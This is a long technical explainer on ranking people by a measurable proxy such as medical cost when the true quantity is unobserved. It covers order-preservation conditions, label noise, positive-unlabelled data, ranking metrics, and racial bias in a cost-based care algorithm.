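# Ranking people by a proxy when the true outcome is unobserved: when the order is right and when it misleads

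## The ranking problem and what counts as a correct order

An organisation ranks people by proxy when it cannot observe the outcome it cares about and orders them by something it can measure instead. Hospitals rank patients for extra care this way, advertisers rank users, welfare agencies rank claimants, and employers rank applicants. The practice works when the proxy puts people in the same order as the true outcome, even if the two differ in every other respect.

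A hospital has 10,000 patients and 100 places in a care programme, in which a nurse phones patients after they go home and arranges their appointments. The hospital wants to give the places to the patients with the greatest medical need. Need is the true quantity, meaning what the decision maker wants to rank by, but it isn't in the hospital's records. The records do show what each patient's treatment cost, so the hospital's analysts use cost as the proxy and predict it for the next year. They base the prediction on age, diagnoses, past admissions and other recorded characteristics, which are called the features, or X. Each patient's predicted cost is their score. The hospital ranks the patients from highest score to lowest and gives places to the first 100. Its capacity is therefore 1% of patients, and its cutoff lies between the 100th and 101st patients.

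A ranking can go wrong because the proxy orders people differently from the true outcome, or because the score predicts the proxy poorly. When cost is the proxy for need, more data and a better model can improve the forecast of cost, but even a perfect forecast selects the wrong patients if cost orders them differently from need. To separate the two problems, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) recommend the "Oracle Test" in *Ground(less) Truth*, a thought experiment in which one imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what concerns would remain. Those concerns are usually about the proxy.

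### Why nobody observes the true quantity

Sometimes nobody ever measures the true outcome. Medical need, job performance and creditworthiness are latent constructs, meaning concepts that no instrument measures directly. Organisations use cost of care, supervisors' reviews and loan defaults as proxies for them. Analysts normally check a predictive model by holding back some of the data and comparing the model's predictions with what happened. As Guerdan and colleagues point out, this check is unavailable for a latent construct, because the held-back data do not contain it either. Medical cost is the standard example of such a proxy. It is plentiful in insurers' billing records, and researchers have traced racial disparities in access to care to its use.

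In other cases the true outcome can eventually be observed, but too late to be useful. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) gives the example of early-childhood education and lifetime earnings. Even a school authority that assigns places by lottery has to wait decades for the result. AIDS researchers looked at viral loads and immune-cell counts well before they could count deaths. Technology companies have the same problem over shorter periods. In *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, short-run effects are those a company sees after seven days or by the end of a typical experiment, while the effects it wants to know about may come much later.

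A third possibility is that the record exists only for people whom someone selected. Doctors confirm acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, with an invasive test, so only patients they send for testing have a firm diagnosis. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on the electrocardiograms of tested patients to predict who would receive a stent or a bypass. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for random scores. Among tested patients, the models' AUROC was 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, for whom the researchers had to use major cardiac events within 30 days as the outcome, it was 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance.

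Doctors' reasons for ordering the test explain this. A doctor who sends a patient with a normal-looking trace for an invasive procedure has usually noticed something else, such as alarming symptoms or a blood result. A normal trace can therefore go together with disease among tested patients, though it does not among untested patients. Some of the drop could come from the change of outcome, since cardiac events are only a rough sign of a missed diagnosis. But that change cannot explain a difference between models that Schubert and colleagues trained. Those trained on kinds of heart attack that show clearly on the trace kept an AUROC of 0.680 to 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which can occur without any change in the trace, fell to 0.310.

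The remaining reason differs from the others because no amount of record-keeping removes it. Suppose the hospital wants to select the patients whom the programme would help most. Let Y be 1 if a patient returns to hospital within 30 days and 0 if not. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if the patient joins the programme and Y(0) if the patient does not. The programme's effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Since a patient either joins or does not, the hospital sees only one of the two values and never the difference. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) places it at the centre of its account of automated decisions.

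Averages are easier to come by. For people with features x, Fernández-Loría, Hou and Loría (2026), in *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?*, define two quantities:

θ(x) = P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x)

β(x) = P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x) − θ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

The baseline, θ, is the probability of the outcome without the intervention. The effect, β, is the change the intervention causes in that probability. Much of the literature calls it the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE. If a programme is meant to prevent the outcome, β is negative when it works, so a "larger effect" here means a larger fall in risk, measured in percentage points.

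Effects are much harder to estimate than baselines. A hospital can estimate baselines from its many patients who never joined a programme. To estimate effects, it needs comparable people with and without the intervention, ideally assigned by lottery. Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025), in *The Amenability Framework*, note that an advertising campaign may influence only 200 or 300 people in every 100,000, which makes it very hard to see how the effect varies across groups. A company that can afford to treat only 1% of its customers may also have no money for an experiment. So organisations that want to rank people by effects often rank them by baselines instead.

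### The sickest and the most helped

"Need" can mean a level, such as how ill a patient is or how likely to return to hospital, or an effect, which is how much the patient would gain from a place in a programme. In *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions*, Marafino, Schuler and colleagues (2020) imagine one patient with a 60% risk of readmission, which a programme lowers by 10 points, and another with a 30% risk, which it lowers by 20. Ranking by risk would put the first patient ahead, even though the second would gain more from the programme.

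| Patient | Risk without the programme | Risk with the programme | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 76% | 4 points |
| B | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| C | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| D | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

Ranking by risk gives the order A, B, C, D, while ranking by effect gives C, B, A, D. If the hospital has one place and ranks by risk, it gives the place to A and gets a fifth of the benefit it would have had from choosing C.

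The orders can also agree. If the programme had removed a quarter of everyone's risk, the falls would have been 20, 15, 7.5 and 2.5 points, and the riskiest patient would have gained the most. In *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021) make roughly this case for ranking people by risk for preventive treatments. They argue that people at high risk have the most room to benefit, and that there are far more data on risk than on effects. They add that some patients may be too sick for the treatment to help. For many interventions, the effects are largest for people with middling baselines.

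A pattern like the one in the table may occur in real hospitals. Kaiser Permanente's 21 hospitals in Northern California ran a follow-up programme that automatically enrolled patients whose predicted risk of readmission or death within 30 days was 25% or more. Marafino and colleagues estimated that the programme helped patients with a predicted risk of about 15 to 35% the most, and helped those at higher risk less. The existing rule required 39,985 interventions a year and prevented an estimated 1,246 readmissions. Enrolling the 20% of patients in each risk band with the largest estimated effects would require 39,648 interventions and prevent an estimated 2,478 readmissions.

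That doubling is a fragile projection because the programme had never enrolled anyone below the 25% line, so the estimates for those patients are based on their resemblance to treated patients above it. The paper's main claim, that the new approach could prevent nearly four times as many readmissions, needs even more caution. It comes from a version with 102,534 interventions, about two and a half times as many, so the gain reflects both a better order and a larger programme.

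Statistics cannot settle whether the hospital should rank on the level or on the effect. A hospital may hold that the sickest have the first claim on its help even where the help does less for them, and Liu and colleagues accept that there can be strong moral reasons for this. They object to decision makers who rank on risk and take for granted that the people at highest risk also benefit most. In the invented example, giving a place to A instead of C means 0.16 more expected readmissions, which a hospital can reasonably accept. Whether a ranking by risk is correct therefore depends on what the hospital has chosen as its true quantity, and the order A, B, C, D is correct for a hospital that wants to reach the patients at greatest risk.

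### The right people, the right order, the right numbers

In *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models*, Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues (2024) distinguish three requirements for how much a score must get right when it is used in place of a causal effect. The same distinctions apply to proxies for any true quantity. Here, m(x) is the expected true quantity among people with features x, and p(x) is their expected proxy value.

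The weakest requirement is correct selection. With k places, the k people with the highest p must be the k people with the highest m. This is enough for a hospital with exactly 100 places, because the order within the 100 chosen patients, or within the other 9,900, doesn't affect who gets in.

Order preservation asks for more. For every two people i and j,

p(xᵢ) > p(xⱼ) exactly when m(xᵢ) > m(xⱼ).

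That is, p must be an increasing function of m, but any increasing function will do. This matters to an organisation that does not know its capacity in advance, such as a company that plans to target 1,000 customers and then has the budget for only 500.

Magnitude accuracy is the strictest criterion and requires p(x) to equal m(x). Decisions that weigh a benefit against a cost need it, at least near the point where the two balance. If a place in the programme is worth its cost only when it lowers a patient's risk by at least 5 points, the hospital should enrol C and B and then stop, but the order C, B, A, D does not show where to stop.

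If a proxy ranks people in the same order as the true quantity, selecting the top k by the proxy gives the correct selection for every capacity k, as Fernández-Loría and Loría prove. Suppose there are no ties and the proxy's top k includes a person i who is not in the true top k. Both groups have k members, so some person j in the true top k must be missing from the proxy's. Then i ranks above j on the proxy but below j on the true quantity, which is impossible if the orders are the same.

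Selecting the right people at one capacity does not guarantee that the order is correct, as the four patients show. With three places, ranking by risk selects A, B and C, who have the three largest falls in risk, but it ranks them in reverse order. With one or two places, the same ranking selects the wrong people. An organisation that checks its ranking at one cutoff therefore learns rather little about any other. Only correct selection at every capacity guarantees the correct order, because the person in kth place is the one who belongs to the top k but not to the top k − 1.

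Exact magnitudes guarantee the correct order, but nearly exact ones do not. Suppose one analyst doubles every fall in risk, estimating 8, 20, 40 and 4 points for four patients, and another assigns each patient the average fall of 9 points. The average squared error is 130 for the doubled estimates and 49 for the averages. The averages are much better by the usual standard of accuracy, but they are useless for ranking because they are all the same, while the doubled estimates rank the patients perfectly.

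### Measuring how good an order is

Real rankings are rarely perfect, so researchers need a way to say how far off they are. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, counts pairs. A pair of people is concordant if both rankings put the same person ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With n people and no ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2),

which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. The four patients form six pairs. Ranking by risk and ranking by effect agree on three of them (A and D, B and D, C and D) and disagree on the other three, so τ = 0.

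Kendall's measure takes no account of what a mistake costs. For that, researchers use the total effect among the people selected, and watch it grow with capacity. In their 2026 paper Fernández-Loría and colleagues call this the prioritization curve. For a score S and a capacity u it is

V(u; S) = E[β(X) · 1{S is in the top fraction u}],

where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 for the people selected and 0 for everyone else. Let each invented patient stand for a quarter of a large population. The curve then gives the readmissions that the programme prevents per 100 people in that population, selected or not.

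| Capacity | Ranking by risk | Ranking by effect | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 6.75 |
| 100% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Ranking by risk does worse than a lottery when up to half the population is treated, and it matches the best possible ranking when three quarters are treated. Nobody can observe the treatment's effect on one person, but the curve requires only average effects over groups, which Yadlowsky and colleagues show how to estimate from a randomized trial.

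Normalized Qini condenses the curve into one number. Let A(S) be the area under the curve between capacities 0 and 1, which is the same as its average over all capacities. Random selection has an area of E[β]/2, half the average effect, and ranking by β itself has the largest possible area, A(β). Then

normalized Qini = (A(S) − E[β]/2) / (A(β) − E[β]/2).

Random selection scores 0 and the best ranking scores 1. People with equal scores enter in random order, so the curve is straight between the rows of the table. The areas are 4.375 for ranking by risk, 6.375 for ranking by effect and 4.5 for random selection. Ranking by risk therefore scores (4.375 − 4.5) / (6.375 − 4.5), or about −0.07, which is slightly worse than random selection.

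Kendall's τ and normalized Qini can compare the same two rankings differently. The orders B, C, A, D and C, B, D, A each get one pair of patients wrong, so τ is 0.67 for both. Normalized Qini is 0.67 for the first, which swaps two patients whose effects differ by 10 points, and 0.93 for the second, which swaps two whose effects differ by only 2.

An average over all capacities can still mislead an organisation that will only work at one of them. If the hospital has one place, the order C, D, B, A removes 20 points of risk and the order B, C, A, D removes 10. With two places, the first order removes 22 points and the second removes 30. Yadlowsky and colleagues describe a measure related to the Qini that gives much more weight to the top of the list, which makes it better suited to programmes with few places. The hospital with 100 places for 10,000 patients operates at the far left of its curve,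 where the average is least informative.

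## When an imperfect record of a hidden state keeps the order

Hospital records are wrong in familiar ways. Doctors miss cases, clerks enter the wrong code, and the cost of care depends on prices and habits as well as on need. None of this spoils a ranking as long as the expected proxy, p(x), is a strictly increasing function g of the expected true quantity, m(x):

p(x) = g(m(x)) for every x.

Only the direction of g matters, because a ranking uses nothing except comparisons. The analyst can rank correctly without knowing g at all.

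The hardest part of the condition to meet is that g must be the same function for everybody. Suppose surgical patients cost more than medical patients with the same expected need. Ranking the surgical patients higher does no harm in itself, and Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2018), in *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise*, define order preservation in a way that allows it. But a surgical patient with slightly less expected need than a medical patient can also cost more, and ranking by cost then puts the two in the wrong order.

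### Constant error rates

The simplest hidden state is one that a person either has or lacks. Suppose the hospital wants to rank patients by their probability of having diabetes, t(x), and trains its model on whether their records show a diagnosis. The model estimates r(x), the probability of a recorded diagnosis. Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of patients without diabetes whose records show it, and let b be the false-negative rate, the share of patients with diabetes whose records do not. If both rates are the same whatever the patient's features, then

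r(x) = (1 − b)·t(x) + a·(1 − t(x)) = a + (1 − a − b)·t(x).

The first term covers patients who have diabetes and whose doctors recorded it, and the second covers healthy patients with a mistaken entry. Their sum is a straight line in t(x) that slopes upward if a + b is less than 1. With a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 40%, true probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% become recorded probabilities of 10.5%, 32.5% and 54.5%. These are poor estimates of the true probabilities, but they rank patients in exactly the same order.

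If the two rates add up to 1, a diagnosis is as likely to appear in the records of healthy patients as in those of diabetics, and every patient gets the same r(x). If they add up to more than 1, the ranking is reversed, because the diagnosis appears more often in the records of healthy patients than in those of diabetics. Carelessness alone is unlikely to cause this.

Errors of this kind still make the order harder to learn. They shrink every gap in risk between patients, here to 55% of its true size, so the model has to detect smaller differences from the same amount of data. Menon and colleagues give a formula for the resulting loss in AUROC. If 20% of patients have diabetes and a model's AUROC is 0.010 below the best achievable on the recorded diagnoses, it is about 0.015 below the best achievable on the true ones.

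An imperfect record does more harm to rules that use a fixed probability cutoff than to rankings. If a hospital wants to enrol everyone with at least a 50% chance of diabetes and applies that cutoff to the scores, in this example it will enrol only patients whose true probability is at least 82%.

### Records that list only some of the positives

Many records contain few false entries but many gaps. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, point out that medical records usually list the diseases a patient has and rarely those they don't have, so a missing diagnosis may mean that the patient is healthy or that they never saw a doctor. Records of clicks on advertisements have similar gaps, because people ignore many advertisements that would have interested them. Researchers call such data positive and unlabelled.

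In the formula, this is the case where a = 0. Write c for the recording rate, 1 − b. A diagnosis appears only if the patient has the disease and someone records it, so

r(x) = c·t(x).

Elkan and Noto (2008) proved this in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They concluded that an analyst can treat every unlabelled person as a negative, even though some are positive, train an ordinary model, and rank people by its scores without any correction. They applied this to a database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes. Biologists knew which proteins belonged in it but had no list of proteins that did not.

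Recovering t(x) itself also requires an estimate of the recording rate, c. Elkan and Noto estimate it by averaging the model's scores over people with a recorded positive. In a simulation where they revealed 20% of the positives to the model, 20 recorded cases gave an estimate of 0.1928. But their derivation assumes that the features of a recorded positive make that person's state certain. If they don't, the average is c times the average t(x) among those people, which is too low. With a recording rate of 0.5 and an average true probability of 0.6, the estimate would be 0.3, and every corrected probability would be too high by two thirds. Because this factor is the same for everyone, the order would not change.

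### When the recording rate depends on the person

A constant recording rate is a convenient assumption, and Bekker and Davis attribute much of its popularity to that convenience, since it lets analysts use standard methods almost unchanged. They also give reasons to doubt it. Whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on how bad the symptoms are and on the person's socioeconomic status, and whether someone clicks on an advertisement depends on where it sits on the page. Let c(x) be the recording rate for people with features x. Then

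r(x) = c(x)·t(x),

and the model ranks people by a product of two things, only one of which the hospital wants.

Take one patient with a 0.40 probability of diabetes and another with a 0.30 probability. Doctors would record the disease at a rate of 0.5 in patients like the first and 0.8 in patients like the second. The recorded probabilities are 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 and 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the patient at lower risk ranks higher. In general, if t(xᵢ) is larger than t(xⱼ), the order flips when

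c(xⱼ)/c(xᵢ) > t(xᵢ)/t(xⱼ).

The ratio of recording rates is 1.6 here and the ratio of true probabilities is about 1.33, so the recording rates win.

The rule is useful even when the recording rates are known only roughly. If they all lie between 0.6 and 0.9, they differ by at most a factor of 1.5, so biased recording cannot reverse the order of two patients whose true probabilities differ by more than that. Because the ratio matters rather than the gap in percentage points, a patient at 2% will still rank above one at 1%, but a patient at 90% may rank below one at 70%. When a condition is common, the order is least reliable at the top of the list, because probabilities close to 1 cannot differ by a large factor.

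*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) gives a rule of the same form for scores that depend on an estimated factor. If the estimate is off by at most a fraction ρ in either direction, two people keep their order whenever the ratio of their true probabilities is above (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). With errors of up to 20%, pairs with a ratio above 1.5 keep their order. The two patients at 0.40 and 0.30 are guaranteed to keep theirs only if the error stays below about 14%.

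Recording rates can also vary considerably without changing the order. Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, assume that positives with a higher true probability are also more likely to have a record. Then both factors in c(x)·t(x) are at least as large for the person at higher risk, and so is their product. Bekker and Davis prove that a closely related assumption preserves the order, and they consider it natural in many applications. For example, diseases with few symptoms are harder to diagnose, and people are more likely to click on the advertisements that interest them most.

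The assumption is stronger than needed to preserve the order. Suppose the recording rate c depends only on the true probability t and falls from 1 for people at almost no risk to 0.5 for people who certainly have the disease, so that c = 1 − t/2. The product ct = t − t²/2 still rises as t goes from 0 to 1. A falling recording rate reverses the order of two people only if it falls proportionally faster than the true probability rises. If c = 1 − 0.8t, the product peaks at t = 0.625, and above that point people with a higher true probability rank lower.

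Neither version allows recording to vary for reasons unrelated to risk. Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) give the example of health insurance in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*. Insured people see doctors more often, so their illnesses are more likely to be recorded, and an insured person can rank above an uninsured person who is somewhat more likely to be ill. The next section discusses the problems that such differences between groups cause.

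### When false entries vary too

Once healthy people can have false entries at varying rates, the formula becomes

r(x) = (1 − b(x))·t(x) + a(x)·(1 − t(x)),

and the conditions get more delicate. Menon and colleagues prove that order survives under what they call boundary-consistent noise. The idea is that the people who fill in the records make most of their mistakes on hard cases, where the true probability is near one half. In full, a(x) and b(x) must add up to less than 1 for everyone and must satisfy three conditions:

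- Both rates depend on the features only through some index that ranks people as t does.
- Neither rate falls as t rises towards one half, and neither rises beyond it.
- The false-negative rate minus the false-positive rate, b − a, never increases as the index goes up.

The proof fails without the last condition. Suppose there are no false negatives, and 40% of healthy patients whose features give them a true probability of one half or less have a false entry, while no healthy patients above one half do. A patient at 0.45 then has a recorded probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.67, while a patient at 0.55 has a recorded probability of 0.55 and ranks lower. If doctors instead miss 40% of the true cases at or below one half and make no other errors, b − a falls as risk rises, and the order holds.

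Menon and colleagues note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For records with no false positives, these conditions would require the recording rate to stay constant up to a true probability of one half, but the order also holds under the assumption of Kato and colleagues, which lets the rate rise throughout.

A record can also be good enough to sort people into two classes but too poor to rank them. Suppose false positives and false negatives have the same rate, ρ(x), which can vary from person to person but stays below one half. Then r(x) is above one half exactly when t(x) is, so a hospital can use r(x) to tell correctly whether each patient is more likely than not to have diabetes. But a patient whose true probability is 0.9 and whose records are wrong 40% of the time has a recorded probability of 0.58, while a patient whose true probability is 0.7 and whose records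 are wrong 5% of the time has a recorded probability of 0.68. Ranking by recorded probability therefore puts these two patients in the wrong order, even though both are classified correctly.

An analyst cannot tell from the records alone whether any of this has happened. Gerych and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, infinitely many combinations of recording rate and true probability fit the same positive and unlabelled data. For example, a recorded probability of 0.24 could come from a true probability of 0.30 and a recording rate of 0.8, or from a true probability of 0.60 and a recording rate of 0.4. One of the assumptions they use to resolve this is that the features fully determine whether someone has the condition, as the pixels of a photograph determine whether it shows a dog. Then t(x) is always 0 or 1, and any differences in r(x) among people who have the condition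 are differences in recording. Everyone with the condition still ranks above everyone without it, but the order among those who have it reflects only how likely their condition is to be recorded. The assumption is plainly false for a disease whose presence can never be determined from a few recorded characteristics.

### Why a proxy that rises with need can still misrank averages

Medical need comes in degrees, which creates a problem that a yes-or-no state does not have. Suppose each patient's cost is exactly the square of their need, so that cost always rises with need. Next year's actual costs are still unknown, so the hospital ranks patients by expected cost given their features. Because expected cost is an average, this ranking can differ from the order of expected need.

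Patient J is on long-term dialysis and will certainly have a need of 5. Patient K is waiting for a biopsy result and is equally likely to have a need of 0 or 8. K's expected need is 4, so J should rank first. But if cost is the square of need, J's expected cost is 5² = 25 and K's is (0² + 8²)/2 = 32, so ranking by expected cost puts K first.

This happens because the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. J's average cost is 25 + 0 = 25, and K's is 16 + 16 = 32. For a given average need, uncertainty raises the average of any proxy that climbs more and more steeply with need, and lowers the average of one that flattens out, such as a bill with a cap.

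Adjusting the scores after training does not help. The square roots of 25 and 32 are 5 and about 5.7, so K still ranks ahead of J. An analyst who knew that cost was need squared would have to take the square root of each past patient's cost before training the model, which would then predict an average of 5 for J and 4 for K. Few hospitals know the relation between cost and need that well. The common practice of training on the logarithm of cost, to reduce the influence of a few very large bills, also changes who ranks first.

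This problem doesn't arise for a yes-or-no state, because it has only two values. If the proxy averages g(0) among people without the condition and g(1) among people with it, the expected proxy is g(0) + (g(1) − g(0))·t(x), which is linear in t(x). The same holds for a state with many levels if the proxy is a linear function of the state. Otherwise, the expected proxy also depends on the spread of need among people with the same features.

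Some pairs of patients keep their order under every increasing proxy. Let N be a patient's need. Patient i is safely ahead of patient j if

P(N > n | xᵢ) ≥ P(N > n | xⱼ) for every level n,

with a strict inequality for at least one level. In words, whatever level of need one picks, i is at least as likely as j to exceed it. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. A third patient, L, who has an even chance of a need of 4 or of 8, helps to show how it works.

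| Patient | Chance of need above 2 | Above 4.5 | Above 6 | Expected need | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J (need is 5) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 5 | 25 |
| K (0 or 8) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 4 | 32 |
| L (4 or 8) | 100% | 50% | 50% | 6 | 40 |

L dominates K, so L ranks above K whether the proxy is need squared, its square root or anything else that rises with need. J and K cross, because J is more likely to have a need above 4.5 but K is more likely to have one above 6. J and L also cross. Squared need happens to put L above J, which is the right order, but a proxy that rises mainly between 4 and 5 would put J first.

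To see why dominance is enough, suppose need is never negative and g is smooth. The expected proxy is then

E[g(N) | x] = g(0) + ∫ g′(n)·P(N > n | x) dn,

with the integral running over all levels of need from 0 upward. The slope g′(n) acts as a weight on the chance of exceeding each level. If all the weights are positive and one patient's chances are nowhere lower and somewhere higher, that patient's total is higher. Dominance is also the weakest condition that works for every g. If j is more likely than i to exceed some level, then a proxy that rises steeply around that level and hardly at all elsewhere puts j ahead.

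A hospital that doesn't know how cost depends on need therefore has to ask whether its patients differ mainly in their expected need or also in how uncertain that need is. If the features shift the whole distribution of need without changing its spread, the patient with the higher average dominates, and expected cost gives the right order. It probably doesn't if the list mixes people in steady chronic illness with people who may turn out to be healthy. A hospital that mostly wants to reach patients in danger of extreme need might accept K being ranked above J, but then it wants to rank patients by something other than average need.

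### Combining several imperfect records

Hospitals often have more than one record of the same state, such as a diagnosis code and a prescription, and would like a single ranking from all of them. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (Lukasik, Menon and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of building one. In label aggregation, the analyst adds up each person's labels, so that someone with a diagnosis and a prescription counts as 2, and trains one model to rank people by the total. In loss aggregation, the analyst keeps the labels separate and trains one model to maximise the sum of the AUROCs for each label.

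Write rₖ(x) for the probability that label k is positive and πₖ for the share of all people who have it. The two methods lead to these ideal scores:

label aggregation: r₁(x) + r₂(x) + …

loss aggregation: r₁(x)/(π₁(1 − π₁)) + r₂(x)/(π₂(1 − π₂)) + …

The first result holds if the penalty for misranking two people is proportional to the difference between their totals. Lukasik and colleagues show that if all mistakes carry the same penalty, label aggregation can produce a ranking that is worse than another ranking on at least one label and better on none.

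The second formula has divisors because AUROC is an average over pairs made up of one positive and one negative person. A rare label has fewer such pairs, so each pair counts for more. A label that 3% of people have therefore gets about five and a half times the weight of a label that 20% have, even though the analyst gave both AUROCs equal weight. For a single label, the divisor is the same for everyone and doesn't change the order. When the features fully determine two labels, the label with the larger weight determines the order whenever the two disagree. Lukasik and colleagues call this label dictatorship. In a search engine, it could rank every relevant but dull page above every engaging but irrelevant one, or the reverse, whatever the user asked for.

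Their experiment on a bank's customer data found a much milder version. They used two labels, having a mortgage and having a loan, and resampled the data so that 90% of customers had a mortgage. Adding the labels gave AUROCs of 0.616 for mortgages and 0.562 for loans, while adding the AUROCs gave 0.626 and 0.555. The difference is small but in the direction the theory predicts. No method predicted loans well; a model trained on loans alone reached only 0.573.

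Balancing the labels is also a different goal from ordering people correctly by a hidden state. If each record has constant error rates that add up to less than 1, every rₖ(x) rises with t(x), and so does any sum of them with positive weights. Both methods then give the right order, so choosing between them makes little difference. The choice matters when the records rank people's risk differently.

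The patients at 0.40 and 0.30 are such a case. Their diagnosis codes gave recorded probabilities of 0.20 and 0.24, in the wrong order. Suppose that prescriptions pick up the disease at rates of 0.7 and 0.5, which gives 0.28 and 0.15. Adding the labels yields 0.48 and 0.39, which restores the correct order because the errors in the two records run in opposite directions. Now suppose that 3% of all patients have the diagnosis code and 20% have the prescription. Adding the AUROCs yields scores of about 8.6 and 9.2, which is the wrong order again, because this method gives most weight to the diagnosis code. An analyst who adds the labels can still favour one record, but has to choose the weights openly and can base them on which record is more reliable.

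## When recording or past treatment differs between people

A ranking can still be right when records are poor, if they are poor in the same way for everybody, but often they aren't. Patients who can easily reach a doctor leave fuller records than equally ill patients who can't, and patients who have already had treatment look healthier than they would have without it. When such differences follow race or neighbourhood, they move a whole group up or down the ranking.

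### The 2019 study of medical costs

Many American health systems run care programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments with primary care doctors. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products at a large academic hospital.

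The software uses one year of a patient's insurance claims to predict the total cost of their care in the next year. Its inputs include age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was also 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher.

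Yet the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

An accurate score can therefore put people in the wrong order. Costs generally rise with illness, so the score can rank patients reasonably well within each race. But a Black patient with 4.8 expected conditions gets the same score as a white patient with 3.8, so a Black patient with 4.3 will typically rank below that white patient despite being sicker.

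Comparing average scores or costs between groups would not have revealed the problem. Black patients had slightly higher scores on average (the 52nd percentile against the 50th) and cost 12% more, so they would not have appeared disadvantaged, even though they had 58% more active conditions.

To measure the consequences of the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a list without it. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. The share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the number of conditions that patients turned out to have, which no hospital knows in advance, so a real model would probably achieve less.

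The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same kinds of features, again without race. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, in data not used for training.

| Model's label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
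|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label changed the group's racial make-up far more than it changed the other columns. Doctors' judgement made up for little of the difference. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen patients at random from the same score bands, 18.3% would have been Black, and if it had chosen those with the most predicted conditions within each band, 26.9% would have been.

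### Access and enforcement

A bill for treatment requires an ill person to see a doctor, the doctor to recommend treatment and the patient to accept it. If one group is 10% less likely than another to complete each step, it generates 73% as many bills for the same illness. Obermeyer and colleagues point to distance, transport, work and child care as barriers even for insured patients, and to mistrust and doctors' attitudes. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients with Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients also had lower costs than white patients for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

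Arrest records have a similar weakness, because an arrest requires both an offence and a police officer who notices it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research from Seattle, where the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. It also cites a study that measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that neighbourhoods with the same amount of speeding received different numbers of tickets. A model that predicts arrests therefore ranks people partly by how closely the police watch them.

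### Untested people entered as healthy

Hospital records also lack information when nobody orders a test. Many researchers record untested patients as negative because a model trained only on tested patients may not apply to everyone else. Common definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, rely on laboratory results, so a patient without a test counts as not having sepsis.

In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) study what happens when doctors test some groups more than others. They call any difference in overall testing rates disparate censorship. Undertesting means that doctors test one group less than another at equal risk, which can happen even when the overall rates match. For example, if one group is sicker and doctors test both at the same rate, they may miss more cases in the sicker group. The chance of a test then acts like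 the recording rate in the previous section and lowers the scores of patients whom doctors seldom test. If doctors use those scores to decide whom to test next, they will keep testing those patients less.

Undertesting does not always create a gap in model performance between groups. It is harmless if the untested patients don't have the disease. If two groups have the same features and the same risks, a model that leaves out group membership performs equally well for both, though missing cases may make it worse for everyone. Chang and colleagues also prove that there is no gap if doctors undertest only the lower-risk group, assuming that the features fully determine who is ill and that doctors test mainly patients above a risk threshold. Undertesting is worrying when it affects the higher-risk group.

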